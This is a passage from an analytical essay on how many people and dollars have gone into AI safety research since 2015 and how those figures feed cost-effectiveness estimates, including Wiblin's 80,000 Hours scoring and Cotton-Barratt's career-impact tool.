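| Others | 0 | 9 | |
| **Total** | **31** | **108** | |

(The 2022 post itself describes growth from zero, not from one person, which would lower the first total to about 25.)

When a reader asked why the historical figures had risen so much, McAleese said he had added organisations and changed the rule. The rule change explains nearly all of the increase. Applying straight-line growth to the 2025 list gives about 33 researchers for 2016, only two more than the 2022 list gives.

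The largest errors in the 2025 reconstruction are easy to correct. Krueger and Steinhardt now lead research groups totaling 24 people, but Wiblin's profile describes Krueger as a PhD student in 2017, and GiveWell described Steinhardt as one in 2015. Counting each of them as one person, and using Farquhar's figures for DeepMind and OpenAI, reduces the total for 2016 from 108 to about 46.

McAleese's 2025 list also leaves people out, and this error is harder to fix. It has only ten technical organisations founded by 2016, while Farquhar found more than 50 organisations of all kinds with AI safety programmes that year. Someone compiling a list in 2025 will easily miss a professor who had a three-year grant from FLI and then moved on to another subject. The corrected figure of 46 therefore omits some people who were working on AI safety at the time and includes some who were not.

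One reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought McAleese's estimate of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and guessed that at most 30 people had been doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that it was too high and gave DeepMind as an example. He suggested that straight-line growth might be more realistic, though it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

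Going back to straight-line growth would lower the 2015 estimate from 56 to about 25, in line with the reader's memory. It would still imply that DeepMind had about 11 safety researchers that year, when Farquhar's figure for 2015 spending is enough to pay for only 2.3 across all of industry. DeepMind did most of its hiring late, and assuming straight-line growth counts much of that hiring in earlier years.

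The constant-size rule also conflicts with a later count. In 2020 the news site Vox reported that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. McAleese's 2025 method gives 154 for that year. If Vox's figure is about right, the method's estimate is roughly three times too high even for 2020.

### Growth since 2017

By 2022 the usual estimate was about 400 people. McAleese counted 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers and rounded them to 300 and 100, with a range for the total of 140 to 761. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The two totals are not independent, because 80,000 Hours averaged three estimates and one was adapted from McAleese's. Another relied on judgements about the organisations in AI Watch. The three ranged from about 350 to 680.

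Counts still depended on how researchers were defined. McAleese found 40 people on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's website in 2022, 32 of them graduate students or interns, and settled on an estimate of 25. A reader who went through the same staff thought that about 6 people were doing alignment research.

For 2025, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 1,100 FTEs, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. McAleese used an AI search tool to help find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. Readers pointed to errors in both directions. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks from very advanced AI. An academic replied that the method misses many university researchers who work on safety but belong to no safety organisation, and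 expected this undercount to be the larger error.

The number seems to have risen since then. The online primer *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate of "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks from very advanced AI, but the basis for this estimate is unclear. AI safety fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone, though many of them will not have gone on to jobs in the field.

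How fast the field has grown since 2017 depends mostly on the starting count. This table compares each one with McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025, with the average growth per year in brackets:

| Starting count for 2017 | Growth to 2022 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical researchers* | *to 300* | *to 600* |
| Todd: 30 | 10-fold (58%) | 20-fold (45%) |
| 2022 list, straight-line growth from zero: 40 | 7.5-fold (50%) | 15-fold (40%) |
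| 2025 list, constant size: 110 | 2.7-fold (22%) | 5.5-fold (24%) |
| *Everyone* | *to 400* | *to 1,100* |
| Wiblin: 100 | 4-fold (32%) | 11-fold (35%) |
| 2025 list, constant size: 224 | 1.8-fold (12%) | 4.9-fold (22%) |

The rows that start from the 2025 list are the least reliable, because the constant-size rule overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. McAleese's reported growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical researchers has the same problem, since he fitted it to these reconstructed numbers.

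Measuring growth from Wiblin's figure of 100 probably also understates it. He gave 100 as an upper limit, and if it included support staff, it is not comparable with the totals for 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that there were around 800 support staff in 2022, in addition to the 400 other people in its estimate. Including them would make the increase 12-fold instead of 4-fold, but the figure of 800 is little more than a guess, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 2,357.

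The 2025 totals, by contrast, include groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which largely do the kind of near-term policy work that Farquhar left out. They also include 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator. The number of technical researchers is therefore a better basis for comparison than the total.

Todd's estimate of 30 technical researchers in 2017 is not quite comparable with McAleese's estimate of 300 in 2022. Todd put the 2022 number at about 100, counting roughly ten groups of ten people, while McAleese included 80 people outside the organisations he listed, many of them independent researchers or students. Todd's two figures imply 3.3-fold growth in five years, or 27 percent a year, compared with 58 percent a year from Todd's 30 to McAleese's 300. McAleese's totals imply that the number doubled to 600 between 2022 and 2025. Combining these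 gives nearly sevenfold growth from 2017 to 2025, about a third of the 20-fold increase from Todd's 30 to McAleese's 600.

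## What did the tallies leave out, and how much does it matter?

Farquhar's total of $6.56 million for 2016 leaves out most of the research that people outside the AI safety community did on related problems. Giving that research partial credit would raise the total to between $7 million and $36 million, depending on how useful it was. High salaries at AI companies could also distort the total, but in 2016 their effect was small.

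Besides verification and near-term policy work, Farquhar left out mainstream research on control (keeping a system within set limits), auditing and transparency (showing why a system behaves as it does). He measured money, so his total includes almost nothing for a few small groups whose members worked for little or no salary, such as a team at Yale studying the global politics of AI.

### Was mainstream research too hard to count?

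One of Farquhar's two reasons for leaving out this research, the difficulty of obtaining budgets, is fairly weak. He estimated AI companies' spending even though he had no published budgets for them either. He could have made a similar estimate for universities, though he would have needed a sample of academics instead of conversations with a few people.

Deciding which research is relevant to safety is a more serious obstacle. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citations and read samples to estimate how much of each group was relevant. They included, as a borderline case, research in which a robot watches a person do something and copies it. For one group of 1,352 papers on how machines learn what people want, their brief gives the relevant share as 81 percent in one table and 56 percent in another.

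Farquhar's total also includes some research similar to the work he left out. Most of the $1.22 million for university research in 2016 probably came from FLI's grants, and many of the recipients were not part of the AI safety community.

### The case for counting academics

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that academics in neighbouring fields might contribute about as much as the explicit AI safety field. The estimate starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then calculates what share of their work is relevant:

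relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims to make current systems safe.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps make current systems safe.
- SL is the share of research on the safety of current systems that also helps with very advanced AI.

Finally, Leech assumed that a unit of this relevant work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of explicit AI safety work.

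The academic field is so large that it matters even if only a tiny share of its work is relevant. Leech cited a review of 2019 research that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the explicit field. After an 80 percent discount, 84,000 academics would match those 110 people if just 0.65 percent of their work were relevant.

If, for example, C is 70 percent, S is 2 percent, CS is 5 percent and SL is 10 percent, the relevant share is 0.55 percent, or 462 researchers before the discount and 92 after it. SL appears in both terms of the formula, so doubling it to 20 percent doubles the discounted count to 185. If research on current systems doesn't help with very advanced AI, SL is zero and academia contributes nothing.

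Leech had little confidence in the exact numbers but thought the method was conservative. It leaves out companies, every academic field except computer science, and the supply of senior academics who can train students, which the explicit AI safety field lacked. One reader, who was helping to introduce AI models in hospital radiology clinics, thought companies were an important omission. Models often fail when real images differ from their training data, so any company selling them has a commercial reason to work on robustness.

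### Does research with other aims help?

Buck, a commenter on Leech's post, gave about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. Buck thought alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems. He estimated that the explicit field did about 70 percent of all useful work. If an 80 percent discount on work outside the field makes its contribution equal to the field's, Buck's estimate implies a discount of about 91 percent.

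Leech listed nine useful ideas from academia, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Buck pointed out that these came from two decades of work, and that Leech considered two results from the explicit field in 2019 alone more significant than any of them. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he knew of. Neither list was systematic, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the overall ratio.

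Two other readers had more specific doubts about topics on Farquhar's list of exclusions. One argued that verification can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody yet knows how to write one for "doesn't manipulate us". The reader from radiology, who otherwise wanted to give companies more credit, thought that more than 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions revealed little about how the models work. If both are right, a large part of the mainstream research deserves almost no credit.

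Another objection is that much of this research would have happened anyway. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly). In borderline cases, Riedel and Deibel, who compiled it, were inclined to drop papers that would exist even if nobody worried about such AI.

This is a sensible test for donors who want to know what their money has achieved, but it does not measure how neglected a problem is. If university departments are going to solve a problem anyway, whatever their motives, an extra researcher adds little by joining them. Buck's objection is therefore the better reason for leaving out mainstream research, because it concerns whether the research helps.

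### How the 2016 total changes

The table applies these views to Farquhar's $6.56 million. If academia's contribution equals the explicit field's after an 80 percent discount, academia must have spent about $32.8 million on relevant work before the discount. Another reader, Vojta Kovařík, thought that not knowing about existential risk might make a researcher's work only 10 percent less useful, but would not have been very surprised if it made the work 98 percent less useful. The rows for Kovařík apply both discounts to the same $32.8 million.

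| View of relevant academic work | Credit for academia ($ million) | Total for 2016 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar: leave it out | 0 | 6.6 |
| Kovařík: 98 percent less useful | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Buck: explicit field does 70 percent of useful work | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Leech: equal contributions | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Kovařík: 10 percent less useful | 29.5 | 36.1 |

Accepting Leech's view lowers AI safety's neglectedness score by 0.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, and even using the highest total lowers it by only 1.5. Todd added that most causes receive indirect help of this kind, so counting it changes their ranking only if AI safety receives an unusually large amount. The effect on value per dollar could be larger, since dividing the same estimated benefit by $13.1 million instead of $6.56 million would halve the result.

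Writing for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) found a similar effect on headcounts in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*. Hilton adapted Leech's method to exclude indirect work and still got a mean of 580 full-time equivalents in technical research, compared with 196 and 267 from two methods based on lists of organisations. The 90 percent interval for the higher estimate ran from 125 to 1,848, which is too wide to establish whether academia added a little or a lot.

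Adding everything together can also hide shortages. One of Leech's readers pointed out that some parts of AI safety can substitute for each other, while others are all necessary. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, a tenfold increase in robustness research does not make up for a lack of alignment research. The academic literature was uneven. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that interpretability, the study of how models work, had contributed most to the field's growth. Researchers paid less attention to long-term topics such as interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) and reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in how its makers measure success).

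### How many papers did each field publish?

Counting published papers is a way to measure the field without budget data. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier to find AI safety articles in a large collection of English-language research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research, and growth of 315 percent over the period.

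These figures imply about 1,900 articles in 2017 if output grew by the same number each year, or 2,200 if it grew by the same percentage. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312 percent over that period, which implies 2,900 to 3,300 in 2018.

ETO defines AI safety very broadly, as research to make AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, verification, monitoring and control. The definition therefore includes most of the technical work Farquhar left out, but it mostly excludes public policy. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, the leading producers are Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles and Tsinghua University with 588. The engineering company Robert Bosch has 93.

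Narrower counts are far smaller. Riedel and Deibel found about 360 items from organisations with a significant safety focus for 2016 to 2020, an average of 72 a year. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted fewer than 20 alignment articles in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Part of that increase came from one of its two sources, a discussion site called the Alignment Forum, which opened only in 2018. By either count, the broad field published at least 25 times as many papers in 2017 as the narrow one.

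If each of 2,000 papers cost $50,000 in staff and student time, the broad field spent $100 million in 2017, about eleven times Farquhar's forecast of $9.09 million for the explicit field. It would have contributed as much to AI safety as the explicit field if each dollar it spent was worth 9 cents of explicit work. The $50,000 is only a guess, and at $25,000 per paper the 9 cents would become 18.

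Mainstream research probably mattered less in 2016 than in 2020, when Leech made the estimate. The robustness papers that Toner and Acharya found hardly existed before 2014, and their number took off only around 2017. Policy shows a similar pattern, as Juric and colleagues found no significant amount of published work on AI policy until 2018. (Research on learning goals from people is older, but Toner and Acharya thought much of it had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.)

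This effect can be roughly estimated from the two fields' growth rates. At the rate ETO found, the broad field's output rose about 2.3-fold between 2017 and 2020. The explicit field grew about 1.7-fold, from Todd's count of 30 technical researchers to the 50 that Vox reported. If the two contributions were equal in 2020, academia's contribution in 2017 was about 70 percent of the explicit field's. Applying that ratio to 2016 lowers the total from $13.1 million to about $11 million.

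### Do high salaries inflate the total?

Farquhar estimated that, because of salary differences, someone who leaves a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI costs roughly ten times as much in his tally, though their impact may not change by the same amount.

His figures show a much smaller difference for MIRI, the largest non-profit. Its budget of $1.75 million for 7 research fellows comes to $250,000 each, including overheads, which is close to the $300,000 he assumed for a researcher in industry. The cost would rise tenfold only for a researcher who started at $30,000 a year, including overheads. That is realistic for a student on a small stipend or a member of one of the groups with little or no pay, but not for a typical researcher at MIRI.

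The MIRI average hides part of the problem, because an organisation does not save a full share of its rent and administration when one person leaves. If MIRI stops paying a research fellow $75,000 and DeepMind starts spending $300,000 on the same person, total spending rises by $225,000 but the field gains no researchers. The warning therefore applies in part even to MIRI, though spending on the researcher in this example rises fourfold, not tenfold.

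High industry salaries had a modest effect on the total because industry made up 24 percent of spending in 2016. Using MIRI's $250,000 for industry researchers as well would lower the total to $6.29 million, and using $30,000 would lower it to $5.12 million, a drop of 22 percent. Even with the $30,000 figure, spending would have grown by 93 percent in 2016 instead of 100 percent, so high salaries explain very little of that year's growth. In a field where companies did 80 percent of the spending, the same $30,000 correction would lower the total by 72 percent.

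Farquhar also mentioned the opposite possibility, that a researcher at DeepMind might be ten times more valuable than the same person elsewhere. He offered no evidence for this, but DeepMind's colleagues and computing power could plausibly make some difference. Counting people instead of dollars avoids the salary problem, but it also leaves out the computing included in the $300,000, which matters for research that depends on large experiments.

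## Where did "ten million dollars a year" come from, and how was it used?

"Ten million dollars a year" was a rounded forecast for 2017. Wiblin used it in his 2017 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, and he almost certainly took it from Farquhar's tally. Farquhar's estimate for 2016, the last full year he covered, was $6.56 million, about a third lower.

Wiblin wrote in the text that global spending on making machine intelligence safe would come to only $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015. His summary table listed "$10m of annual funding" without a year, so anyone who read only the table could not tell that the figure was a forecast.

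The figures in the text match the $9.09 million and $3.28 million in Farquhar's post, rounded to the nearest million. Farquhar wrote the post for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which 80,000 Hours was then part of, and AI Impacts republished it. Wiblin also explained the terms technical research and strategy research, the two largest categories in Farquhar's table. He may have reached $10 million by rounding up $9.09 million, or by adding the $1 million that Farquhar assumed for CFAR, which brings the forecast to about $10.1 million.

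80,000 Hours had already used $10 million a year as an upper limit in April 2016, before Farquhar's tally. Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was a one-off donation and is unrelated to the annual total.

Critch's total of about $9 million a year came from the same database as Farquhar's forecast, so it does not confirm that forecast. Most of the projects Critch counted were small. The 24 technical projects shared $5 million and had a median annual budget of $100,000, while 20 related projects shared $4 million and had a median of $57,000. Critch expected spending to at least double within one or two years, which would have made the $10 million figure out of date.

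Others began to use the forecast as a current figure. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, wrote in *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* (2017) that AI safety funding "is now about $10 million per year".

The estimate of fewer than 100 people may partly come from the same source. Wiblin cited one footnote for both that number and the $9 million, although Farquhar gave no headcount for the whole field. Perhaps Wiblin converted the money into people. According to *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours implicitly allowed about $100,000 a year per worker. At that rate, $9 million pays for 90 people. If Wiblin did this, the headcount was derived from the spending forecast and cannot be used to check it.

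### Comparisons with AI development and medicine

Wiblin wrote that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up the development of machine intelligence as on making it safe, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. With AI safety at $9 million, these ratios imply more than $900 million for AI development and about $234 billion for biomedical research.

The ratio for AI development was cautious. According to provisional data from AI Impacts, equity deals with AI startups totaled about $5 billion in 2016, 550 times Farquhar's forecast for AI safety, and were growing by around 50 percent a year. The $5 billion includes some money that startups spend on sales and offices, but it also excludes research inside large companies such as Google.

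Dividing by the 2016 total of $6.56 million would raise the ratio for biomedical research from 26,000 to about 36,000. By either number, AI safety was a tiny field. To say what an extra dollar would achieve, Wiblin also needed to estimate the size of the risk and how far additional work would reduce it.

### How Wiblin scored AI risk

The profile has a score for each of the three factors in 80,000 Hours' framework. The last column of this table shows what nearby scores mean:

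| Factor | Score | Wiblin's estimate | Nearby scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | 1 to 10 percent risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 14: solving the problem cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point; 16: by 10 points |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million a year | 10: $1 million; 6: $100 million |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling effort reduces the risk by about 1 percent | 2: 0.1 percent; 6: 10 percent |

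Two points represent a factor of ten, so one point represents the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Because the scales are logarithmic, adding the scores multiplies the quantities they represent.

80,000 Hours equates a total score of 28 with a problem where one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001 percent. AI risk scores 27, one point lower, which makes the reduction about 0.0003 percent, or roughly 1 in 300,000.

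The same answer follows from the estimates. A scale score of 15 is halfway between 14 and 16, which on a logarithmic scale is a risk of 3.2 percent. If doubling the effort takes 100 extra people and removes 1 percent of that risk, the risk falls by 0.032 percentage points, or about 0.0003 percentage points per extra person.

The result depends on using 3.2 percent as the middle of the range. Treating every value from 1 to 10 percent as equally likely gives an average of 5.5 percent instead, which raises the scale score to about 15.5 and the value of an extra person by around 70 percent.

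Another mismatch is that Wiblin estimated the risk of a "serious catastrophe", while the scale measures the risk of extinction. Humanity might recover from some serious catastrophes. If only half of them were permanent, the value of an extra person would fall by half.

The solvability score was the hardest to support. 80,000 Hours had recently replaced a qualitative score with the percentage of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. It suggested that doubling might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 percent for a problem where progress is easy, but by only 1 percent where progress is slow. Wiblin scored AI safety as a slow problem, even though he expected rapid early progress because so few people had worked on it. These views are compatible if good early research does little to reduce the risk until AI companies use it.

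80,000 Hours considered solvability generally the hardest factor to assess, and wrote that scores for problems needing new techniques usually rest on judgement. It called the conversion from total scores to impact extremely approximate and preferred to use the scores to compare problems. Either of Farquhar's totals would be adequate for that, since the neglectedness score would be 8.1 with $9.09 million and 8.4 with $6.56 million, and both round to 8.

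### What a dollar would achieve

Wiblin's estimates also imply a value per dollar. The usual unit is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point, here of the probability of catastrophe. A 1 percent risk is 100 basis points, and removing 1 percent of it lowers the probability by 1 basis point. If the risk is 10 percent, the same proportional cut is worth 10 basis points. The cost is then:

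cost per basis point = cost of doubling effort ÷ (risk in basis points × share of risk removed)

If doubling effort costs $10 million, reducing the risk by one basis point costs $10 million at the low end of Wiblin's risk range and $1 million at the high end. At the 3.2 percent risk behind the scale score, it costs about $3.2 million.

Wiblin meant 1 percent of the existing risk, which is easy to misread as a full percentage point. Under that misreading, doubling effort would remove 100 basis points of risk at only $100,000 each, making AI safety look 10 to 100 times more cost-effective than Wiblin's estimates imply.

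A more serious problem is that $10 million is an annual amount, and Wiblin did not specify how long the extra spending had to last. The 1 percent reduction would cost $100 million if the spending had to last ten years, and $1 billion if it had to last the whole century that the risk estimate covers, ignoring any discount for later spending.

Denkenberger converted similar figures into a cost per life by assuming that an existential catastrophe from AI would kill 9 billion people. On that assumption, one basis point is worth 900,000 lives in expectation. Applying this to Wiblin's estimates gives:

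| How long the extra effort lasts | Total cost | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10 million | $1 million to $10 million | $1 to $11 |
| 10 years | $100 million | $10 million to $100 million | $11 to $111 |
| 100 years | $1 billion | $100 million to $1 billion | $111 to $1,111 |

For comparison, Denkenberger cited GiveWell estimates of $900 to $7,000 per life for global health programmes. AI safety still looks much cheaper if the extra effort has to last ten years, and the two ranges overlap only if it has to last for most of the century. The comparison counts only people alive at the time of the catastrophe.

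The one-year row is probably too favourable. A year is barely enough for a new researcher to learn the subject and finish a project, and it would make little sense to train 100 people and then let them go. Ten years seems a more natural reading of "doubling effort", although the profile doesn't make clear which period was meant.

### How much the choice of total matters

Dividing by $6.56 million instead of $10 million lowers the cost of a basis point by 34 percent, and so raises the value of each dollar by 52 percent. The 2016 figure was less of a guess, but the forecast of $9.09 million was more relevant to someone deciding where to give in 2017, because their money would add to that year's spending.

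This correction assumes that Wiblin thought in terms of doublings. He might instead have directly estimated the effect of another $10 million at 1 percent. In that case his estimate did not depend on the existing total, and replacing that total with $6.56 million would leave the cost per basis point unchanged.

A small donor needs the marginal value, which here is the value of the first extra dollar. Write *b* for the benefit of one doubling and *D* for current spending. Under the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours thought most likely, raising spending from *D* to *x* brings:

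total benefit = *b* × log₂(*x* ÷ *D*)

The average benefit per dollar over one doubling is *b* ÷ *D*. The value of the first dollar is the slope of the curve at *x* = *D*, which is *b* ÷ (*D* × ln 2), or about 1.44 times the average. By the time spending has doubled, the slope has halved, so the last dollar is worth about 0.72 times the average. In a field that starts at $10 million, the first extra $5 million brings 58 percent of the benefit of doubling, and the next $5 million brings 42 percent.

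The effects of changing the total and of looking at the first dollar multiply. This table assumes that the extra effort lasts one year:

| Total used | Average cost per basis point | Cost at the first extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.0 million to $10 million | $0.69 million to $6.9 million |
| $9.09 million (forecast for 2017) | $0.91 million to $9.1 million | $0.63 million to $6.3 million |
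| $6.56 million (estimate for 2016) | $0.66 million to $6.6 million | $0.45 million to $4.5 million |

A dollar is about 2.2 times as valuable in the bottom right of the table as in the top left. That is modest compared with the tenfold range in Wiblin's risk estimate, or the tenfold difference between paying for one year and paying for ten. A solvability score of 2 or 6 instead of 4 would also change the answer tenfold.

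In the 2022 successor to Wiblin's profile, Hilton put spending at around $50 million in 2020 and the risk at around 10 percent. If doubling effort for a year still removed 1 percent of the risk, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost $5 million, five times the 2017 figure for the same level of risk.

Ten doublings would take annual spending from $10 million to just over $10 billion. With logarithmic returns, if each doubling removed 1 percent of the remaining risk, all ten would remove less than 10 percent of it. This is hard to reconcile with Wiblin's view in the profile that humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort. Either later doublings would remove a larger share of the risk than the first, or 1 percent was too low, or the necessary effort was far larger than anything then under discussion.

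All of these costs assume that donors can turn money into research. Wiblin believed that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, except at groups such as MIRI that could not easily get academic grants. If he was right, an extra dollar would usually achieve less than the calculation suggests, and an extra capable researcher would achieve more. This may be why he mainly encouraged readers to work on the problem themselves and treated donating as a reasonable alternative for people who could not.

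### Other estimates from the same period

Two other estimates from 2017 did not use the ten-million-dollar figure to calculate the value of a dollar, although both look as if they should depend on it.

Denkenberger wanted to know whether AI safety was a better use of money than preparing alternate foods, which people could produce without sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Examples include mushrooms and bacteria that feed on natural gas. He proposed spending about $100 million on alternate foods, mostly within a few years, and pointed out that this would temporarily exceed the $10 million a year he used as the figure for AI safety.

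He estimated the value of AI safety work using part of a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared charities. The model gave a probability of averting existential catastrophe of between 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, with a mean of 8 × 10⁻¹². The mean corresponds to $12.5 million per basis point of risk averted, and the range to between $2.5 million and $250 million. The model put the risk from AI this century at about 4 percent, after allowing for expected safety work.

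The mean is close to the top of the $1 million to $10 million range from Wiblin's estimates, but this is largely a coincidence. Denkenberger used a much larger funding figure and was much more optimistic about solvability, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Denkenberger took the AI figure to be the value of a dollar once total commitments had reached $3 billion, which is 300 times Wiblin's annual total. If returns are logarithmic, a value of 8 × 10⁻¹² at that point implies that doubling the $3 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points. That is roughly 40 percent of the 4 percent risk, compared with Wiblin's 1 percent.

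The Oxford Prioritisation Project built its model to evaluate donations to MIRI and calculated costs per researcher. *Quant model for AI safety donations* gives the project's figure as $1.8 million for a MIRI researcher's whole career, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. This is 18 times the $100,000 that 80,000 Hours implicitly allowed for a year's work. If doubling the field in Wiblin's calculation means hiring 100 people for their whole careers at $1.8 million each, it costs $180 million, and a basis point costs $18 million to $180 million.

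The project also had to estimate whether MIRI's research would succeed. In the discussion of *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one reader objected to an annual probability of 1 percent, which the modellers had admitted was "pretty made up", and saw no reason why it could not be one in a million. Another replied that the model used a range of probabilities that MIRI would solve its research agenda, rather than using the annual figure directly. The range had a mean of 18 percent, about what a 1 percent chance each year would produce over twenty years.

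The second reader defended 18 percent as reasonable and argued that researchers generally solve the questions they set themselves far more often than one time in a million. This is a fair argument against the one-in-a-million figure but weaker support for 18 percent. Researchers usually choose questions they expect to answer, whereas MIRI had chosen its agenda because it thought the problem was important.

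## Why did some estimates divide by the field's future size?

An extra researcher adds to the work of everyone who contributes before dangerous AI systems exist, including people who have not yet joined the field. Some authors therefore divided by the size they expected the field to reach. If the field will grow tenfold with or without one newcomer, dividing by its present size can make that newcomer look several times more valuable than they are.

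Dewey and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, built this idea into an interactive tool on the website of the Global Priorities Project. The tool asked users to estimate:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work people will do
- the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert
- the size of that community when people build the risky systems

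It used the answers to estimate the probability that one person's career in AI safety would avert an existential catastrophe. Dewey expected the result to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One reader complained of now being confused about two quantities, the risk and the effect of doubling, instead of one. Another commenter found it much easier to judge a reasonable range for each quantity than for the final probability.

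### How the calculation works

Dewey noted that Cotton-Barratt had never spelled the method out, but it follows from an assumption that Cotton-Barratt (2015) made in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, returns to work on it are roughly logarithmic. Write *p* for the risk, *d* for the share of it that a doubling averts, and *N* for the eventual size of the community:

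chance that one career averts catastrophe ≈ *p* × *d* ÷ *N*

Suppose the risk is 10 percent, doubling the community would avert 1 percent of that risk, and the community eventually has 1,000 members. Doubling it would then lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so each of the 1,000 extra people would reduce the risk by one in a million. Using the 100 people that Wiblin's 2017 profile gave as the community's size at the time, each extra person would reduce it by one in 100,000.

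This is the average over the whole doubling. The first extra person is worth 1.44 times that average, for the same reason as the first extra dollar, so the exact formula for one more career is *p* × *d* ÷ (*N* × ln 2). This correction is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two community sizes.

The risk in the formula is what remains after all future safety work. Dividing by 100 strictly requires the risk that would remain if the field stayed at 100 people. In this example, that risk is 10.3 percent instead of 10 percent, which hardly matters. If each doubling averted 10 percent of the risk, the remaining risk would be about 14 percent.

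The same theory offers a check on the 1 percent. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a problem needs some fixed but unknown amount of work, and that people's uncertainty about this amount is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. If people have done *z* units of work without success, and the problem needs at most *y* units, then:

share of remaining cases that a doubling solves = ln 2 ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *z*)

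A doubling solves 10 percent of the remaining cases if their difficulty spans three orders of magnitude, and 5 percent if it spans six. The difficulty would have to span thirty orders of magnitude for a doubling to solve only 1 percent. A user who answers 1 percent therefore probably believes that research cannot prevent most of the bad outcomes, perhaps because AI companies would ignore it. If research could prevent only a fifth of them, and the difficulty of that fifth spanned six orders of magnitude, a doubling would avert 1 percent of all the bad outcomes.

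### Does early work count for more?

One reader of the tool argued that the work people do now will be the most valuable per person, so the number working near the end may be a poor guide to its value. Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding people can't speed it up. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the tool missed something but guessed that the error was less than a factor of ten. He had used the field's eventual size only as a convenient stand-in, and thought that anything raising it would probably also raise the field's size in the years before.

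Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report allows a rough test of this reply, because it contains two models that err in opposite directions. In the direct-value model, extra work now has no effect on how much other people do, so the right denominator is all the work, past and future, that people do before they need a solution. In the growth model, work attracts more work, and raising the total to date by 1 percent also raises it by 1 percent at every later date. The right denominator is then the work done so far. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two.

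Suppose the field grows by 20 percent a year, from 100 people now to 1,000 when the risky systems arrive about 12.6 years later. If it also grew at that rate in the past, its members will have done about 5,500 researcher-years of work by then, of which about 550 are already complete. Someone who joins now and stays until the end contributes 12.6 researcher-years, or 0.23 percent of the final total. In the growth model, that person's first year of work raises the total by about 0.18 percent, and each later year has a smaller effect because the field is larger. These effects add up to 0.9 percent over the whole career.

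| Denominator | One career's share | Chance of averting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual size (the tool) | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| All past and future work (direct-value model) | 0.23% | 2.3 in a million |
| Work done so far (growth model) | 0.9% | 9 in a million |
| Present size | 1% | 10 in a million |

The tool gives a lower answer than the direct-value model because most members of a growing field join late and have less time to contribute than someone who joins now. Dividing by the field's present size gives nearly the right answer if newcomers bring in others in proportion. It also gives the right answer if the field stops growing, or if the risky systems arrive before the field has time to grow.

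In this example Cotton-Barratt's guess holds, since even the growth model gives only nine times the tool's answer. But if the field grew a hundredfold, the direct-value model would give 4.6 times the tool's answer and the growth model 99 times. So the guess is safe only if early researchers have a limited effect on how many people follow them.

Early researchers can also affect what later people work on. Dewey conceded that the tool ignored both this influence and the need to do some research in sequence, but worried that including them would over-complicate an estimate that would always be rough. Leaving out the influence could matter a lot. A researcher whose ideas made 1,000 later colleagues 1 percent more productive would add as much as ten extra people, and one who led them into fruitless work could do more harm than good.

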